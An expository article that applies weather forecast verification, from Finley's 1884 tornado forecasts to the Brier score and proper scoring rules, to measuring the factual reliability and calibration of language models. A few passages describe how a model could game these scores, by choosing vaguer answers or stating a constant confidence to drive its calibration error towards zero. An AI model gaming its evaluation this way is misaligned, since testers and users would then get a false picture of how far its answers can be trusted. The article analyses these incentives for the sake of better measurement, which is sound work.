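# Using weather forecast verification to measure the factual reliability of language models

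## What weather forecasters check and what factuality tests report

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what happened. Weather services verify their forecasts to learn how good they are, whether they are improving, and which of two forecasting systems is better. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery note that meteorologists developed many of the methods for assessing and ranking forecasters.

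Researchers test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a similar way, by asking them factual questions and marking the answers. If the model also gives a probability that its answer is correct, the result is very like a forecast, which attaches a probability to a yes-or-no outcome, called the event. In a weather forecast the event might be rain at an airport before midnight, while for a language model it is usually "this answer is correct" or "this statement is true".

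Most factuality tests only count right and wrong answers. Weather forecasters did the same until 1884, when a dispute over tornado forecasts showed how misleading that count can be.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In March 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing experimental tornado forecasts, twice a day, for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Each forecast described conditions in a district as favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes over the next 8 hours, or in some cases 16. To check the forecasts Finley read "favorable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavorable" as a forecast of none. He counted a tornado forecast as right only if a funnel cloud had clearly passed through the district in the period. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled three months of results into a table that Finley himself never drew:

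| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right. He published it by month and district, and the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* gives the range he claimed as 95.6 to 98.6%. For the pooled table, accuracy is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%, the figure later writers usually attribute to him.

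Two months after Finley's paper, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal. His reply, which the blog post *Finley's Tornado Predictions* reprints, praises the project's progress before turning to the fallacy. Gilbert objected that Finley had calculated his percentage as if "tornado" and "no tornado" were equally difficult forecasts, when tornadoes occurred on fewer than 2 occasions in 100. Anyone who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions, without looking at a weather map, would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time.

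That frequency, 51 out of 2,803 or 1.8%, is the base rate, or how often the event happens overall or within a group of similar cases. Weather forecasters call it climatology. An accuracy figure means very little without it. An accuracy of 96.6% would be excellent for an event that happens half the time, but Finley would have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. A test of factual statements can have the same problem. If 90% of the statements are true, a model that answers "true" every time scores 90%.

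Other calculations suggest that Finley's forecasts had some skill. In 1893 the climatologist Wladimir Köppen regrouped the table by forecast to see what weather had followed each kind. A tornado came after 28% of the tornado forecasts and 0.9% of the others, a ratio of about 33 to 1. Gilbert had earlier subtracted the hits expected by chance. Someone who placed 100 tornado forecasts at random among the 2,803 occasions would expect about 1.8 hits, and Finley had 28. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, worked out the random forecaster's whole table and concluded that Finley had some real skill. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle called Finley's percentage "a striking and, perhaps, much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations". On its own, the 96.6% misleadingly made the forecasts look nearly perfect, and comparing it with Gilbert's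 98.2% misleadingly made them look worse than useless.

### Probability forecasts and the Brier score

Finley had only two forecasts to choose from, and neither could express a 28% chance of a tornado. A probability forecast can, because it assigns the event a number between 0 and 1. However, a single outcome can never prove a forecast of 28% wrong.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a way to score such forecasts. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability c and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

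Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, from 0 for perfect forecasts to 1 for forecasts that are always certain of the wrong outcome. The original formula in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds the error for rain to the error for no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.

Suppose a model answers four questions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the answers at 0.9 and 0.8 are correct. The squared differences between confidence and outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, and their mean is 0.125. A model that stated 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. The wrong answer at 0.6 accounts for most of the score.

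Under the same formula, Finley's forecasts score 0.0339 when read as probabilities of 1 and 0, which is worse than the 0.0182 for "never a tornado". Stating the base rate of 1.8% on every occasion scores slightly better, at 0.0179. Replacing Finley's "tornado" and "no tornado" with the frequencies that Köppen found, 28% and 0.9%, gives 0.0153, the best score of the four. This comparison slightly favors Finley, because nobody could know those frequencies until the season was over. Still, it shows that much of the problem was the format. His warnings carried information, but because he had to answer yes or no, 72 of them counted as false alarms.

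Brier used the base rate in this way, as a comparison forecast that anyone can score. In his example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. The forecasters' probabilities score 0.095 in modern units, while forecasting 30% every time, the best possible constant forecast, scores 0.21.

He also worried that some forecasters were "playing the system", because under many scoring systems they had found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to work out the weather. This is called hedging, or stating a probability other than the one the forecaster believes in order to get a better score. A proper scoring rule removes the motive to hedge, because forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) formally defines a rule as proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the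 true distribution of outcomes, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one.

For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes and c the one it states. Then

expected loss = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²
= (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on c, and (c − p)² is smallest, at zero, when c = p. For a belief of 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for honestly reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5, and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

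The squaring matters because, if the loss were the plain distance between c and the outcome, a forecaster with a belief of 0.7 would expect to lose 0.42 by stating 0.7 and only 0.30 by stating 1. The best policy would then be to round every likely event up to a certainty. A proper score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe, but it doesn't make their beliefs accurate. A forecaster who believes 0.7 when the event happens one time in five will state 0.7 and score badly.

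### The joint distribution

By early 1885 Finley's critics had proposed several new scores for his table, and the scores differed. Gilbert's chance-corrected ratio was 0.216. The philosopher Charles Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he had raised a false alarm, which gives 0.523. Doolittle's measure, equal to what statisticians now call the squared correlation, was 0.142. All three scores are correct, but they summarize the same four counts in different ways, and each loses some information.

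A century later Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, proposed starting one step earlier, with the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes. This is the relative frequency of every combination of a forecast and what followed it. Finley's table, with each cell divided by 2,803, is a joint distribution of the smallest possible kind. According to Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, it holds everything relevant to the quality of the forecasts except their timing. (Ten errors in one bad week look the same in the table as ten errors spread over a year.)

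Murphy and Winkler factor the joint distribution in two ways. Write f for the forecast and x for the outcome:

p(f, x) = p(x | f) p(f)
p(f, x) = p(f | x) p(x)

The calibration-refinement factorization, which uses p(x | f), starts from the forecasts. Finley forecast a tornado on 3.6% of occasions, and a tornado followed 28% of those forecasts. The likelihood-base rate factorization, which uses p(f | x), starts from the weather. Tornadoes occurred on 1.8% of occasions, and Finley had forecast 55% of them. Someone deciding whether to take shelter after a warning needs the 28%, while someone who wants to know how many tornadoes arrive without a warning can work it out from the 55%.

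A language model's answers fit into the same kind of table, with a row for each level of stated confidence and columns for correct and incorrect answers. The 90% row shows what share of the answers given with 90% confidence were correct. The incorrect column shows what share of the model's errors were stated with 90% confidence. A model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other.

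The drawback of the full table is its size. Three numbers determine Finley's table once the total is known. The table for a model that states its confidence in steps of ten percentage points, from 0 to 100%, has 22 cells and needs 21 numbers. Brooks and Doswell calculate that a joint comparison of two systems, with 11 possible forecasts each and 11 possible outcomes, needs 1,330. Few datasets can fill tables that large, so summary scores are still necessary, and the full table shows what information each score leaves out.

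Brooks and Doswell compare two hypothetical forecasters. One is off by one degree on each of ten days, while the other is exactly right on nine days and off by ten degrees on the tenth. Both have a mean absolute error of one degree. Brooks and Doswell's own data cover 590 forecasts of the daily high in Oklahoma City. When one computer product predicted a cooling of about 5°F, there was no real change more than half the time. The product's mean absolute error does not reveal this. Its mean error, in which warm and cold misses cancel, was −0.62°F, which shows that the forecasts were too cold on average but not which ones were responsible.

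### Three kinds of goodness

All of this concerns how well forecasts match outcomes, but people also mean other things when they call a forecast good. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three kinds of goodness: consistency, quality and value.

Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. It is hard for an outsider to check, and Brooks and Doswell left it out of their study because they had no access to what the forecasters had privately thought. Proper scoring rules encourage consistency indirectly, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Murphy argued that a loss of consistency also affects a forecast's quality and value. In a passage Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Murphy described the habit of leaving uncertainty out of forecasts as an extreme form of inconsistency.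 A chatbot's unqualified answer to an obscure question looks much like an example of this.

A language model can write a probability or confidence phrase in its output, which is its verbal confidence, and it also assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that either of these can match the facts well while the other does not. It is less clear whether the internal probability counts as a judgement, but researchers can read it in models that expose it, whereas nobody could read Finley's own judgement.

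Quality is the match between forecasts and outcomes, which the joint distribution describes and the Brier score measures. Value is the benefit that somebody gets from acting on the forecast. The online guide *Forecast verification* gives clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of a forecast with high quality and almost no value. Finley's project ended in 1887, when General William Hazen ordered a stop to tornado forecasting because he believed the predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes. Counting hits and misses could not have settled whether he was right, because the harm depends on how people respond to warnings. A language model can likewise be accurate but of little use if it only tells its users what they already know.

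### What factuality tests report

Tests of language models mostly stay within quality, and they cover only part of it. Three measures are common.

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It does not show which answers to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. One gives its errors low confidence, while the other states errors and correct answers in the same tone, so the first is more useful even though their accuracy is equal. An admission of ignorance also scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model can raise its accuracy by guessing.

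A hallucination is a false or unfounded statement that a model presents as fact, and the hallucination rate is the share of responses that contain one. Some tests calculate the rate over all questions, and others over only the questions the model attempted. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 20% by the first method and 25% by the second, so readers need to know which one a test uses. The rate doesn't measure how confidently the model stated each falsehood, so an error stated with 55% confidence counts the same as one stated with 99% confidence.

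Expected calibration error (ECE) does use confidence. A tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. Brier made the same kind of comparison in 1950 for 85 rain forecasts, and found that it rained after only half of the forecasts that gave a chance of 80% or more. ECE does not measure whether the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It also depends on where the tester draws the bins, and it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence because it averages absolute gaps.

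Two hypothetical models illustrate the omission. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Model A gives 70% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 90% confidence for 60 answers, 54 of which are right, and 40% for the other 40, 16 of which are right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Hallucination rate | 30% | 30% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 |

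The models score the same on all three of the usual measures, but only a user of model B knows which 40 answers to look up. Like a forecaster who states the base rate every day, model A gives a figure that is correct on average but no help with any particular case. The Brier score differs between the two models, and splitting it into its reliability, resolution and uncertainty terms shows why.

AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, would also distinguish the two models. With ties counted as half, model A scores 0.5, the value for a coin toss, and model B scores about 0.79. But AUROC depends only on the ranking of the confidences. If every confidence that model B states were 20 percentage points lower, its AUROC would still be about 0.79, even though the confidences would then be badly wrong.

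Developers seldom publish even ECE, which is used mainly in specialist research on calibration. For their 2026 paper, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense read the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gives a measure of calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published some years earlier, included one and showed how training on human feedback had affected it, but the later releases did not continue the practice. The two researchers present their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The pattern is still clear enough for what developers publish, but the review does not cover what they measure internally.

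Their remedy is to report a calibration score next to accuracy. They argue that developers could do this straight away, because calibration measures need only a confidence and a correctness mark for each answer, and most current benchmarks already supply both. This seems right about the correctness marks for multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Confidence is harder to get, because someone has to extract it from the model or ask for it, and they concede that the confidence a model states shifts with the wording of the prompt. Long free-form answers are harder still, since there may be no single answer whose correctness or probability anyone can measure.

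The choice of score for that column also matters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a model can push its ECE towards zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, as model A does. If a leaderboard added only ECE, a version of Gilbert's objection would apply, because a model could score well by always stating "70%", just as a forecaster could by always saying "no tornado". Printing the Brier score beside the score for always stating the base rate would reveal this, because both are 0.21 for model A.

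## Choosing the event to be forecast and grading the outcome

Before anyone can score a rain forecast, somebody has to decide what counts as rain, where, and by when. The builder of a factuality test faces a similar decision, which is what outcome the model's probability refers to. There are three main designs. Take the question of when John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts, to which the answer is 1884:

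| Design | What the model receives | What the model gives | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-answer | The question | "1884", with 80% confidence | "The answer I gave is correct" |
| Fixed-claim | The statement "Finley began in 1886" | 15% | "This statement is true" |
| Fixed-options | The question and the choices 1882, 1884, 1886 and 1888 | 10%, 70%, 15% and 5% | "This option is correct", for each option |

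The own-answer design is the closest to how people use a chatbot, since they ask a question and want to know whether to trust the reply, but it is also the least like weather forecasting.

### The model's influence on its own event

The theory of proper scoring rules assumes that forecasters cannot affect what they forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly. The assumption holds for weather forecasters, whose forecasts don't affect the rain, but it fails for a model that forecasts whether its own answer is correct, because the answer it writes determines the outcome.

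When models are graded on their confidence in their own answers, two models that take the same test are forecasting different events. The base rate of the own-answer event is the model's accuracy, so the uncertainty term, the base rate times one minus the base rate, also differs between models. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 200 four-option questions to 15 models and one human volunteer, who stated their confidence only in the option they chose. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right and the volunteer 70.5%, yet their Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.103 and 0.105. The uncertainty term was 0.143 for the model and 0.208 for the volunteer. The volunteer therefore got almost the same score on events that were harder to forecast, like a forecaster in a city with changeable weather who matches the score of one in a desert.

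The same thing happens in an experiment from *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026). Four small open models each wrote notes on passages without seeing the later questions, then forecast whether a reader with only the note would answer correctly. The reader was right in 140 of 960 cases for one model and 171 of 960 for another, so the base rate ranged from 14.6% to 17.8%. The researchers therefore had to calculate a separate constant forecast for each model.

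Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work out how far accuracy alone can move the score. If a model states the same confidence c every time and a share a of its answers is correct, then

Brier score = a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c²
= c² + a(1 − 2c)

If two models state 90% confidence in every answer, the one that is correct 60% of the time scores 0.33 and the one that is correct 80% of the time scores 0.17, even though both assign confidence in the same way. Yang and colleagues conclude that raw scores mix calibration with accuracy. This is a problem for someone comparing how models assign confidence, but less of a problem for a user, because "90%" is less misleading when it comes from the more accurate model.

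The proof that the Brier score is proper shows where the influence comes in. The expected loss is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), and a weather forecaster can reduce only the first term, because p depends on the weather. A model chooses its answer, and p depends on the answer. Suppose a model believes with probability 0.6 that Finley began in 1884, and with probability 0.98 that he began in the 1880s. If it states its confidence honestly, it can expect to lose 0.24 by answering "1884" and only 0.02 by answering "in the 1880s", so the score favors the vaguer answer if the grader accepts it. (A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score perfectly.)

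The stated confidence is less of a problem. Once the model has given its answer, the confidence it states doesn't change whether that answer is correct, so the model still gets the best expected score for that answer by reporting its confidence honestly. Forecasts that change their own outcomes are harder to deal with. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policy makers to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. Sometimes no forecast can be correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, simulated forecasters who could influence outcomes and found that the error in their predictions was often greater than 5–10%. A factuality test can avoid this problem if the grader never sees the stated confidence.

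Boeken and colleagues suggest making forecasts conditional, for example "many cases if there is no distancing". A model's confidence in a given answer is also conditional, since it applies only if the model gives that answer. However, they prove that ordinary proper scores can fail for conditional forecasts when the forecast influences which condition arises. A model that chooses its answer to improve its score has a similar influence.

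### Fixed claims and fixed options

The fixed-claim design again puts the model in the position of a weather forecaster, because its answers don't affect whether the statements are true. All models then share one base rate and one uncertainty term, and testers can compare them claim by claim. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) uses 48,680 true and false statements on six topics in eight languages. Every statement is translated into each language, so researchers can also compare a model's judgements of the same facts in Hindi and English.

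Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models the same 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. On the more recent half of the questions, always stating the base rate scores 0.216 for five of the models and 0.217 for the sixth, which gave fewer usable responses. Because the models got the same questions, the researchers could subtract one model's squared error from another's on each question. By this measure, the larger of two Qwen2.5 models beat the smaller by 0.024.

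The builder of a test sets its base rate, which may differ from the rate among the claims that users meet. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses claims from three collections. Those from the two Wikipedia-based collections divide evenly into supported, refuted and undecided, while two thirds of those from AVeriTeC are refuted. Suppose a warning sign is nine times as common in refuted claims as in other claims. For a claim with that sign, the correct probability of "refuted" is 82% in the balanced sets and 95% in AVeriTeC. A model without information about the mix can therefore look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on the other, with the same knowledge.

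Fixed claims also test judgement rather than recall. Recognizing that "Finley began in 1886" is false is a different task from producing the year 1884. The builder's statements may not include the falsehoods that a model would invent.

Yang and colleagues tried a compromise in which two models answer a question and each then states its confidence in both answers. They compared the resulting ranking with the usual own-answer ranking by ECE, and with the rankings from two methods that keep each model's own answers but adjust for accuracy. In 45.8% of comparisons on FreshQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, shared answers reversed the usual ranking and neither of the other two methods did. This happened in 33.3% of comparisons on TriviaQA, which is also open-ended, but in only 4.2% on the multiple-choice set MMLU-Pro. Some of these reversals may be due to chance. When the researchers resampled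 their data, the typical reversal from any of the three methods held up about 92% of the time. They recommend shared answers as a diagnostic rather than a replacement for the own-answer test, partly because a model may favor its own answer over a better one.

In the fixed-options design, if exactly one of four options is correct, each option has a base rate of 25% and an uncertainty term of 0.1875, whichever model takes the test. Brier's original formula covers this case by adding the squared errors for all the options. The forecast in the table, with 70% on the correct year, scores 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.125, compared with 0.75 for putting 25% on each year. This score takes into account how the model divided the remaining 30%, which the own-answer design ignores. But a model can find the correct answer by ruling out the other options, and users rarely supply a list of options.

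Fixed claims or fixed options are safer for ranking models, but testers need the own-answer design to find out how far users can trust what a model tells them.

### Grading mistakes as observation error

Every design needs a way to determine whether the event happened. For weather, this is a rain gauge or an observer, and both are sometimes wrong. According to the verification guide hosted by the Australian research body CAWCR, meteorologists usually ignore these errors, "rightly or wrongly", and this is acceptable if the observation errors are much smaller than the forecast errors.

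Some weather researchers correct for errors in the observations used to check forecasts. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) distinguishes the truth, which nobody observes, from the imperfect data that forecasters check against. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) scores forecasts against one dataset while treating another as the truth, and then swaps the two. Someone testing a language model with two graders could score its answers against one grader's verdicts while treating the other's as the truth, and then swap them.

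For a language model the observer is usually a program or another language model. Suppose it marks a share e of correct answers wrong and the same share of wrong answers correct. If the true frequency of correct answers is q, the frequency that the tester sees is

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = q + e(1 − 2q)

With e = 0.05, answers that are truly correct 95% of the time appear correct 90.5% of the time, a true rate of 50% stays at 50%, and a true rate of 5% appears as 9.5%. A perfectly calibrated model therefore looks overconfident when it states high probabilities, and its expected Brier score on the 95% answers rises from 0.0475 to 0.088. No group of answers can appear more than 95% correct on average. The condition for ignoring observation errors therefore fails for the most reliable answers, where the grader may make more mistakes than the model.

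Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula for unequal error rates. If the grader passes a share s of the correct answers and fails a share t of the wrong ones, then

apparent frequency = (s + t − 1)q + (1 − t)
q = (apparent frequency + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

They estimate s and t from a sample of answers that people have also marked. In their example, the grader passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones, so it overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the figure is above 75%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one correction for two models can bias the comparison if the grader's error rates differ between them. This caution should also apply to a calibration curve, because a grader may make more mistakes on a model's low-confidence answers.

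In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) audited their graders before measuring confidence. Marks from a human check of 200 graded outputs, about 50 from each of four automatic graders, matched the automatic marks on 195 (97.5%). All five errors were in mathematics, where the grader for symbolic expressions had marked correct answers wrong because of their formatting, which reduced agreement for that grader to 90%.

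The symmetric formula doesn't fit these errors because they all went one way. If a grader fails 10% of correct answers and never passes a wrong one, a true accuracy of 95% is measured as 85.5%. The audit found no mistakes on the factual questions, which is reassuring. But finding no errors in the other three graders' 150 or so outputs is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%.

### Long answers

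A biography contains many claims, some right and some wrong, so "this answer is correct" is not a useful event to forecast. Most testers instead treat each claim as a separate event with its own outcome. They use a language model to split the text into short claims, then check each one against Wikipedia or search results.

Cutting a response into claims can introduce errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of the claim "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film it means. Longer claims keep their context but may be only partly true. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) concludes that neither extreme is ideal. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, also ran the same scoring program twice on the same responses, and it produced identical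 lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses.

Grading is also harder than for short answers. Two of the researchers on that study labelled 300 claims by hand, and the program agreed with their consensus on 84%. Where the annotators agreed with each other, the program was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, partly because it counts a true claim as false when its search finds no support. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points. A calibration curve for the same text would drop by a similar amount, and the model would look more overconfident.

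Other graders make the opposite error and accept claims that are wrong. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert reviewed 100 claims that the automatic checker had accepted and found five errors. All were small departures from the guideline, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The sample deliberately included many claims on which two automatic judges had disagreed. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims are wrong.

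A model has more influence over the event being forecast when its answers are long, because it controls how many claims it makes. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, about 94.5% of the claims were correct in the 100-word versions and 90.5% in those of around 500 words. They attribute most of the fall to the model running out of facts it has learned well. A model that writes less can therefore have a higher base rate without having learned more facts.

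In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band, Li and colleagues proposed judging a long answer by the forecasts a reader makes from it. They turned a quiz question into a request to write a paragraph on its topic, and the model answered with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...". A reader, either a person or another language model, then saw the original question and the paragraph, and had to give probabilities for the possible answers without using outside knowledge. If those probabilities are calibrated, the model is "linguistically calibrated" for that reader.

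Scoring the forecasts that readers make from a text measures what the text leads them to believe, and the text doesn't need to be split into claims. Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with a proper score of the reader's forecasts as the reward. Readers of its text had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than readers of text from versions trained only for factual accuracy, and their answers were at least as accurate.

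One drawback is that the quiz question tests only the part of the paragraph relevant to it. Another is that a different reader might interpret the same phrases differently. The ECE also uses the reader's most likely answer, which depends on what the model wrote, so the event still differs between models. In a further test on biographies of 500 people, Band and colleagues went back to grading separate claims and converted confidence phrases into numbers. A model given only the first stage of their training was unexpectedly more accurate in this test than the model trained for factuality. They attributed this to its less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

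Later work has mostly attached confidence to smaller pieces of text. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train models to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. They test this on text the model writes itself and on a fixed text that every model scores. These tests correspond to the own-answer and fixed-claim designs, applied to long answers. They introduced the fixed text because differences in content made models hard to compare. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports ECE and Brier scores separately for claims and for sentences. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) keeps confidence phrases but treats each as a range of probabilities that readers might perceive.

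Claims from one answer are not independent events. If a model was trained on little text about an obscure chemist, most of its claims about her will be doubtful. If it confuses her with someone of the same name, they may all be wrong. One mistake can also lead to another, as when a wrong birth year produces a wrong age.

Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighboring claims, and almost none between claims further apart. When they put a false fact into the first sentence of a biography, the second sentence's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Errors therefore seem to spread very little through a text. But the correlations measure each claim against the average for its own answer, so they don't capture how much worse some answers are than others.

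The usual adjustment, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets out for groups of similar prompts, divides the number of items by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation within groups. The 490 biographies that Amatya and colleagues scored for their untrained model contain about 27.6 claims each, or some 13,500 in all. If ρ were 0.1, these would carry as much information as about 3,700 independent claims.

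Testers can allow for this by resampling whole answers instead of single claims when estimating the uncertainty of a score. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* does something similar with groups of claims that are variants of one another. Grouping by answer may not be enough, since two of the five errors in the cardiology review were the same wrong threshold in different answers.

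## Getting a usable probability from the model

A rain forecast comes with its probability already written down. A language model's answer usually doesn't, so the tester has to obtain one, and there are five common ways to do it:

| Source | How the tester gets a number | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence as a number | Ask for a probability from 0 to 100% | Any chat model | A few words of output |
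| Verbal confidence as a phrase | Ask for a phrase such as "likely" and convert it | Any chat model, plus a value for each phrase | A few words of output |
| Token probability | Average the probabilities the model gave to the pieces of its answer | The model's token probabilities | None, or one more pass over the text |
| Agreement among samples | Ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answer recurs | Any chat model whose replies vary | About ten times the cost, for ten samples |
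| Classifier on internal states | Train a small program to predict correctness from the model's internal numbers | The model's internals, plus thousands of graded answers | Very little per answer once trained |

### Numbers and phrases

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. In their test, ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ended each question by asking for a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 100 means certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. This method works even if the developer gives access only to the model's text output.

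However, asking a model for its confidence can change its answer. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, added a confidence field to the reply format of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Accuracy fell from 81% to 80% on their main test and from 65.4% to 60.4% on six other sets of questions. A tester can avoid this by asking for the confidence in a second message, after the model has answered. But Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that chat models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's message.

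Phrases such as "tossup" are closer to how people talk, but they have to be converted into numbers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a table of 115 phrases from research on how people interpret them, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. The table puts "tossup" at 0.50 and "definite" at 0.99. The numbers people assign to these phrases don't always fit how a model uses them. When GPT-4o's phrases were converted this way, they separated right from wrong answers fairly well on science questions, but did worse than chance on arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset.

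One reason may be that models and people interpret some words differently. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a probability to each of 11 phrases. On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people do. But they put "possible" at about 51%, compared with 37% for people, and also rated words such as "unlikely" too high. A user may therefore take "possible" to mean a lower probability than the model would assign to it. The experiment used the words on their own, so it does not show how often the answers that models call "possible" are correct.

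As an alternative, Duan and colleagues give the phrases the values that best fit the model's record of right and wrong answers. This makes the phrases well calibrated on those answers by construction, so a tester needs fresh answers to check the calibration. Ghosh and colleagues first gave each confidence label the observed accuracy of the answers that carried it, but replaced these values with fixed ones because the method was circular.

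A tester can also define the phrases in the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). If the model hedges in its own words instead, a second language model can estimate the confidence the text conveys. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one method.

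### Token probabilities

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it writes "1884" as two tokens, "18" with probability 0.9 and "84" with probability 0.4. The probability of the whole answer is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Long answers would nearly always score low on this measure, so researchers often use the geometric mean:

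token score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This gives 0.6 for "1884". Neither figure is the probability that the answer is correct. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one year may still split it between "1884", "in 1884" and "March 1884", which lowers the score of each.

The score also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already given on four datasets, and calculated the token score of each answer after different prompts. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers changed too, and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so on average it ranked answers better than the token score did after the bare question, but worse than the token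 score did after the original prompt. Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is neutral, and that a model checking its own answers should use the prompt that produced them.

The choice of tokens also matters. Alves and Vermeersch got an AUROC of 0.80 using only the answer's tokens and 0.64 using the whole reply, most of which was formatting and explanation.

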